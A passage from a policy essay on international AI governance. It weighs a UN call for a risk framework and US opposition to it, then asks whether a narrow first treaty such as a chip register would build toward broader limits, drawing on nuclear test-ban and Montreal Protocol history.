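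In early December 2026, governments were still far from an enforceable agreement. On 23 November, Guterres had asked them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, by late 2027. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that this could start with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

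American opposition is the largest obstacle. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Other governments also disagree about the UN's role. On 25 November a UN committee approved a draft resolution on civilian uses of AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

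The campaign involved diplomats from more than 20 countries and held six workshops in its first six months. The same six areas of risk came up at every workshop, which the organisers see as a sign of possible convergence. But people who attend a workshop on red lines probably agree with each other more than governments do. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

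### Whether to start with a narrow treaty

Supporters of a narrow first treaty expect it to create staff, habits and trust that a broader one could use. Wasil and colleagues describe an example from arms control, an American inspection agency that began in 1988 with a treaty on a single class of missiles. When the broader START I treaty followed, the agency trained inspectors for it and escorted Russian inspectors around American sites. Its successor did the same work under New START. In AI, Velasco and colleagues credit regular summits with turning talk into commitments. At Seoul in 2024, for instance, governments got companies to promise to present risk management plans at the next summit, in Paris.

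The argument against starting narrow is that a small success can satisfy people who wanted a large one. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground. Radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public, soon declined, and so did the pressure for a full ban. The two superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A comprehensive ban opened for signature only in 1996 and has never come into force. The 1963 treaty may not be the only cause, because negotiators had already failed to agree on inspections for a full ban, and the alternative might have been no treaty at all.

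A narrow treaty can also stay weak. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and its members have still not managed to add inspections.

The Montreal Protocol avoided the problem of the 1963 test ban treaty because its first step left the public's main worry in place. Halving CFCs would not have closed the ozone hole, so people who cared about it still wanted deeper cuts. The first step also created the reports, expert panels and yearly meetings needed for later cuts. A first AI treaty is therefore most likely to lead to a second if it builds something the second will need and doesn't remove the main reason for wanting a second.

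A ban on tools for abuse imagery is worth having for its own sake, but it does poorly as a step towards limits on superintelligence. The links it would create between police forces would be little use for inspecting data centres, and dealing with one of the AI harms that parents find most alarming could weaken public pressure for broader limits. A nuclear promise would build very little, but it would take little effort and give the US and China something to agree on. Gene-synthesis rules would need experts who keep updating a list, much like the ozone panels. The chip register does best, because it would train inspectors and set up secure ways to share data, and few people would think it had solved the problem.

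Political will can also grow, so one agreement doesn't necessarily leave less of it for the next. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But many more states are willing to talk about AI than to accept obligations. In 2025, the General Assembly approved informal discussions of military AI in general by 167 votes to 5. The narrower resolution on nuclear command got 49 fewer votes in favour, probably because it included demands.

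Delay may be the larger risk of starting with narrow limits. At the pace of the ozone negotiations, even one AI treaty would not come into force until 2030, and a second treaty that waited for the first would come later. Governments could avoid some of this delay by setting up the chip register while they negotiate limits. Chips are already spread across many countries, and the longer governments wait to start counting them, the more inspectors will have to trace.
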